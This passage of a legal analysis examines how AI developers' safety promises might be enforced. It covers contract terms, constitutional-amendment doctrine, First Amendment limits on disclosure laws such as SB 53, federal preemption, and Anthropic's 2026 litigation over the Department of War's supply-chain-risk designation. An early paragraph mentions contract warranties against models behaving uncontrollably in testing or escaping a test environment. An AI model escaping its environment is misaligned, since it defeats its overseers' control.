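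Few customers could persuade a developer to give up control over training, but they could ask for narrower contract terms. Spencer Fane advises buyers of AI services to require a warranty that the models have not behaved uncontrollably in testing, and prompt notice if a model escapes a test environment. A large customer could also ask for a right to cancel and recover its fees if the developer weakened a named safeguard. The developer could still weaken it, but would lose money each time a customer used that right.

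Who the other party is matters as much as the wording. A rival developer would strongly want to enforce a pause, but an agreement between competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law. An investor might agree to release the developer when pausing became expensive. A foundation with no shares in the company would be less tempted to do so, and unlike the FTC, it would not change its priorities with each administration. But its trustees could still be persuaded that the developer should not stop while its competitors carried on, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust might have been in February 2026.

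## What does constitutional law add, and whom does it protect?

Courts in several countries have voided amendments to national constitutions that followed every required procedure. Critics of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could borrow the judges' reasoning that some changes are invalid because of what they do. In the United States, though, constitutional law is more likely to help a developer resist a regulator than to help anyone hold the developer to an old promise.

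### When a constitutional amendment is unconstitutional

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, sued in 1970 over land reforms that threatened the monastery's property. While his case was pending, India's Parliament amended the constitution to confirm its own power to change any part of the document. In *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled by seven to six that Parliament could amend every article but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The judges in the majority listed different features of that structure, including democratic government, secularism and the separation of powers. The court upheld most of the amendments but struck out a clause that stopped courts from checking whether certain laws served their declared purpose.

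In 1975 a lower court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament for campaign violations. Her government declared a state of emergency, and Parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from reviewing her election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment but let her keep her seat, because Parliament had also rewritten the ordinary election laws she had broken, and the doctrine did not prevent that.

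Israel has a series of Basic Laws instead of a single constitution, and the Knesset, its parliament, can amend most of them by a simple majority. In July 2023 the Knesset voted 64 to 0, with the opposition boycotting the vote, to amend one of them so that courts could no longer cancel decisions by the government or its ministers for being unreasonable. All 15 judges of the Supreme Court heard the challenge and ruled on 1 January 2024. Twelve held that the court could review a Basic Law in extreme cases. Eight voted to strike down the amendment, holding that it was such a case because it severely damaged the core of Israel's democracy.

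The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai defends such rulings in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He argues that the people hold the original power to make a constitution, and that the constitution delegates a narrower power to amend it to a legislature or another body. That body cannot use its delegated power to destroy the constitution that granted it. In his view, an amendment that replaces the constitution's basic principles is in effect a new constitution, which only the people can adopt. He thinks judges should intervene less when the amendment procedure involves the people more directly, for instance through a referendum.

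Critics object that the doctrine gives unelected judges the last word. Voters who dislike an ordinary constitutional ruling can support an amendment to reverse it, but under this doctrine judges can reject the amendment too. Judges can also abuse this power. In 2015 a Honduran court used similar reasoning to set aside the constitution's own ban on presidential re-election, and the sitting president then won a second term. Roznai can reply that the people may still adopt a new constitution, but few countries could do that without an upheaval. American courts have never struck down an amendment to the federal constitution because of its content.

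### Is a founding mission like a constitution?

A critic of version 3.0 might adapt Roznai's argument to Anthropic. The critic would argue that the directors received their powers to serve the company's purpose, developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and so cannot use those powers to destroy that purpose. On this view, dropping the promise to pause training destroyed it, so a court should void the change.

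The purpose is in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, and the board's power is delegated. But that power comes from Delaware's corporation statute and the shareholders, not from humanity, and the statute lets the board and shareholders together change a company's purposes. In Roznai's theory, the people can object that a delegate has exceeded its powers. The shareholders are a company's nearest equivalent to the people, and they can approve the change.

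The argument's weakest claim is that dropping the promise destroyed the purpose. The Responsible Scaling Policy is not part of the certificate, much as the election laws that India's Parliament rewrote for Gandhi were important but not part of the constitution. Anthropic also defended the change as serving its mission, and a judge would have to reject that argument before finding that the company had abandoned the mission.

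Citizens cannot easily leave their country, so they also need protection from those who can amend its constitution. Shareholders, by contrast, can sell their shares, and customers can cancel. The wider public cannot opt out of a catastrophe, but that is a reason for a legislature to regulate Anthropic, and it does not give a judge authority to enforce the company's policy as a constitution.

The comparison works better for OpenAI, because charity law already protects its nonprofit's mission, though not the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

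### Constitutional duties bind the state

Under what lawyers call the state action rule, American constitutional duties bind only governments, with rare exceptions such as the ban on slavery. In *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v Halleck* (2019), two film-makers complained that the private nonprofit running New York's public-access television channels had suspended them for criticising it. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five to four because running such channels was not a job that only governments had traditionally done, even though the city had chosen the nonprofit and state law regulated it heavily.

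Developing AI is not such a job either, so Anthropic has no constitutional duty to the public to keep its promises. But if officials compelled a particular decision or made it jointly with the company, a person whose rights it violated might have a constitutional claim because the government took part.

The public also has little chance of using the Constitution to make the government step in. In *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin left a four-year-old boy with his father despite repeated reports of beatings, and the father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the state generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence. European human rights law goes further. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights agreed with an association of older Swiss women that Switzerland had done too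 little about climate change. A similar case about AI might push a European government to regulate developers, but it would not void a developer's policy.

### Making a developer speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people and companies or to make them speak. In *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post notices about state-funded services that included abortion. A law that dictates what someone must say usually has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and few such laws meet that test.

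Courts apply a looser test when the government requires factual disclosures in commerce. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Some courts have since accepted other purposes, such as informing shoppers where their meat comes from.

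*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most worrying precedent for California's SB 53. A 2022 California statute required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company state its views on contested political questions, and that the reporting rules probably failed the strict test. California later agreed not to enforce the rules. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that websites assess how their features might harm children, partly because it made them give opinions on a disputed subject.

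A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give opinions about catastrophic risk, on which experts disagree sharply. California would answer that the law requires a company to describe, in its own words, how it handles its own product, and that companies published such descriptions voluntarily before the law existed. The state's argument seems stronger for the framework, which consists mostly of tests, thresholds and procedures, than for the justification a developer must publish after a material modification. Anthropic's reason for version 3.0 was a judgment about how its competitors would behave, which a court could easily regard as opinion.

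### Words and conduct

If a court ordered Anthropic to put "we will pause training" back on its website, the company would have to publish a promise it no longer intends to keep in every case the old policy covered. A judge would probably find such an order very hard to justify under the First Amendment, and it would not make anybody safer.

A court could instead order Anthropic not to train a model above a specified capability level unless certain security measures are in place. That order would regulate the company's conduct. In *Sorrell v IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, but repeated that governments can regulate commerce and conduct even if this incidentally burdens speech. For instance, an employer who must stop discriminating by race must also take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

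Developers might reply that training a model is expression, since they choose the values that shape its answers. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though the government may still regulate what code does. The developers' argument would be strong against a rule about the political opinions a model may express, but weak against a rule about protecting model weights from theft, because securing the weights does not change what the model says.

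Judges can also order a company to correct a false impression. The maker of Listerine had claimed for decades that its mouthwash helped prevent colds. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order requiring the company's advertisements to say that Listerine did not. A developer that had misled customers about how firm its promise was might have to tell them that it had withdrawn the promise. A company can also accept limits on its speech in a settlement, which is one reason consent orders can go further than orders that a judge imposes.

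### Fair warning and a fair hearing

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar governments from taking liberty or property without due process of law. A regulator must usually give a company notice and a chance to respond before penalising it, and the rule must be clear enough for the company to know what it forbids. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out the broadcasting regulator's findings against Fox and ABC over fleeting swearwords and brief nudity. The Court had earlier allowed the regulator to adopt its stricter policy, but the regulator had not given the networks fair notice that it would punish these broadcasts.

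SB 53 does not define "material modification", so a developer facing a penalty for a small unpublished edit could make a similar argument. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had deleted a capability threshold, because any reasonable reader would call that material.

### Will federal law override the states?

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

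An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the task force must persuade judges that a state law conflicts with federal law or violates the Constitution. It might argue that California is regulating the whole country's AI industry, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules for pork sold in the state, even though nearly all of that pork comes from other states.

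Congress has a surer way to override state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Neither this draft nor the Senate one that Stan described, which would also override state AI laws, appears to have become law by early December.

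The House wording would probably suspend SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including their duties to publish and justify a modification. California's suit against OpenAI and the state's agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit might survive, because they rest on general consumer protection and charity laws that do not target AI. But developers would surely argue that a state was using a general law to regulate model development, and whether that argument succeeded would depend on Congress's final wording.

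### The Department of War's demand

In 2026 the federal government pressured Anthropic to loosen a safety commitment. Anthropic's dispute was with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The dispute concerned the terms on which customers may use Claude, not the Responsible Scaling Policy, which limits what Anthropic itself does.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department began asking Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous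 weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic adopted version 3.0, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave it three days to accept the new term. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

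Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of them. In both cases Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its statutory powers.

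In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a conflict. The court ruled for the department by two to one on 25 September.

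| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, even if its motives are good |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough, given the urgency |
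| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The rulings can coexist because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. The majority held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that surrounding words such as "sabotage" show that Congress meant hostile and deceptive acts, not openly stated contract terms.

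Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but the judges disagree about the facts. In the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept giving it work. The department acted only when negotiations failed. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the restrictions themselves had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. In its own memorandum, the department complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the department completed the designation, an official told the company that a deal was "very close".

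Katsas's account better explains the timing of the measures, but Lin's better explains how far they went. A department that only wanted a supplier with different terms could have bought from someone else without stopping its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. But Katsas was reviewing the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin was also reviewing the wider ban.

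Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing a contract term is not speech, even when the company explains its principles. It adds that Anthropic might have a claim if the government made it create custom expression, as the Supreme Court recognised for a wedding website designer in *303 Creative v Elenis* (2023). Thayer (2026), who supports the department, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

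On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that they would agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, Anthropic remains subject to one designation, having won against the other.

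### Persuasion and coercion

Lin relied partly on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA. According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

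The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten legal punishment to suppress its views. Judges look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court nonetheless held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

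Hegseth's ban on contractors resembles Vullo's alleged pressure on insurers, since both worked by frightening a group's business partners. Vullo allegedly applied it in private, while Hegseth announced his ban on social media. The D.C. Circuit would answer that a government may choose its own suppliers, a freedom that a regulator talking to insurers does not have.

### What this means for a stricter regulator

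A regulator who wants Anthropic to restore its promise to pause can say so publicly and bluntly, and can threaten to enforce a valid law. New York's new AI office will be part of the department that Vullo ran. From January, its officials could warn a developer that the state will seek a penalty unless the developer publishes a missing justification. They could not tell insurers to drop the developer in retaliation for its chief executive's repeated argument that unilateral pauses do not work.

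The case would be harder if an official offered to overlook an unrelated violation in exchange for Anthropic restoring the promise. The official would say the aim was safer training, which is conduct, and Anthropic would say the official was using a threat to make it publish a statement. If a statute required the pause, the official would be in a much stronger position, because the demand would just enforce that statute.

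Lin also objected to the government's procedure, saying it had announced its punishment before making the required findings, kept changing its reasons and given Anthropic no chance to correct a misunderstanding about whether the company could alter Claude after the department installed it. A regulator that put its concerns in writing, heard the company's reply and asked for no more than it needed would avoid most of these problems.

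The D.C. Circuit's ruling would also help a future administration that wanted more caution. If the government can exclude a company for refusing "all lawful uses", it can presumably decline to buy from one that refuses to secure its model weights. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn an anti-espionage law into a way to coerce suppliers. That danger exists whether officials want looser or tighter safeguards.

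The government faces constitutional limits even as a customer. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because it governed what the groups professed, not just how they spent the money. A department could therefore require strong security for every model it buys, but it would have a weaker legal case for making Anthropic declare, as company policy, that developers ought to pause.
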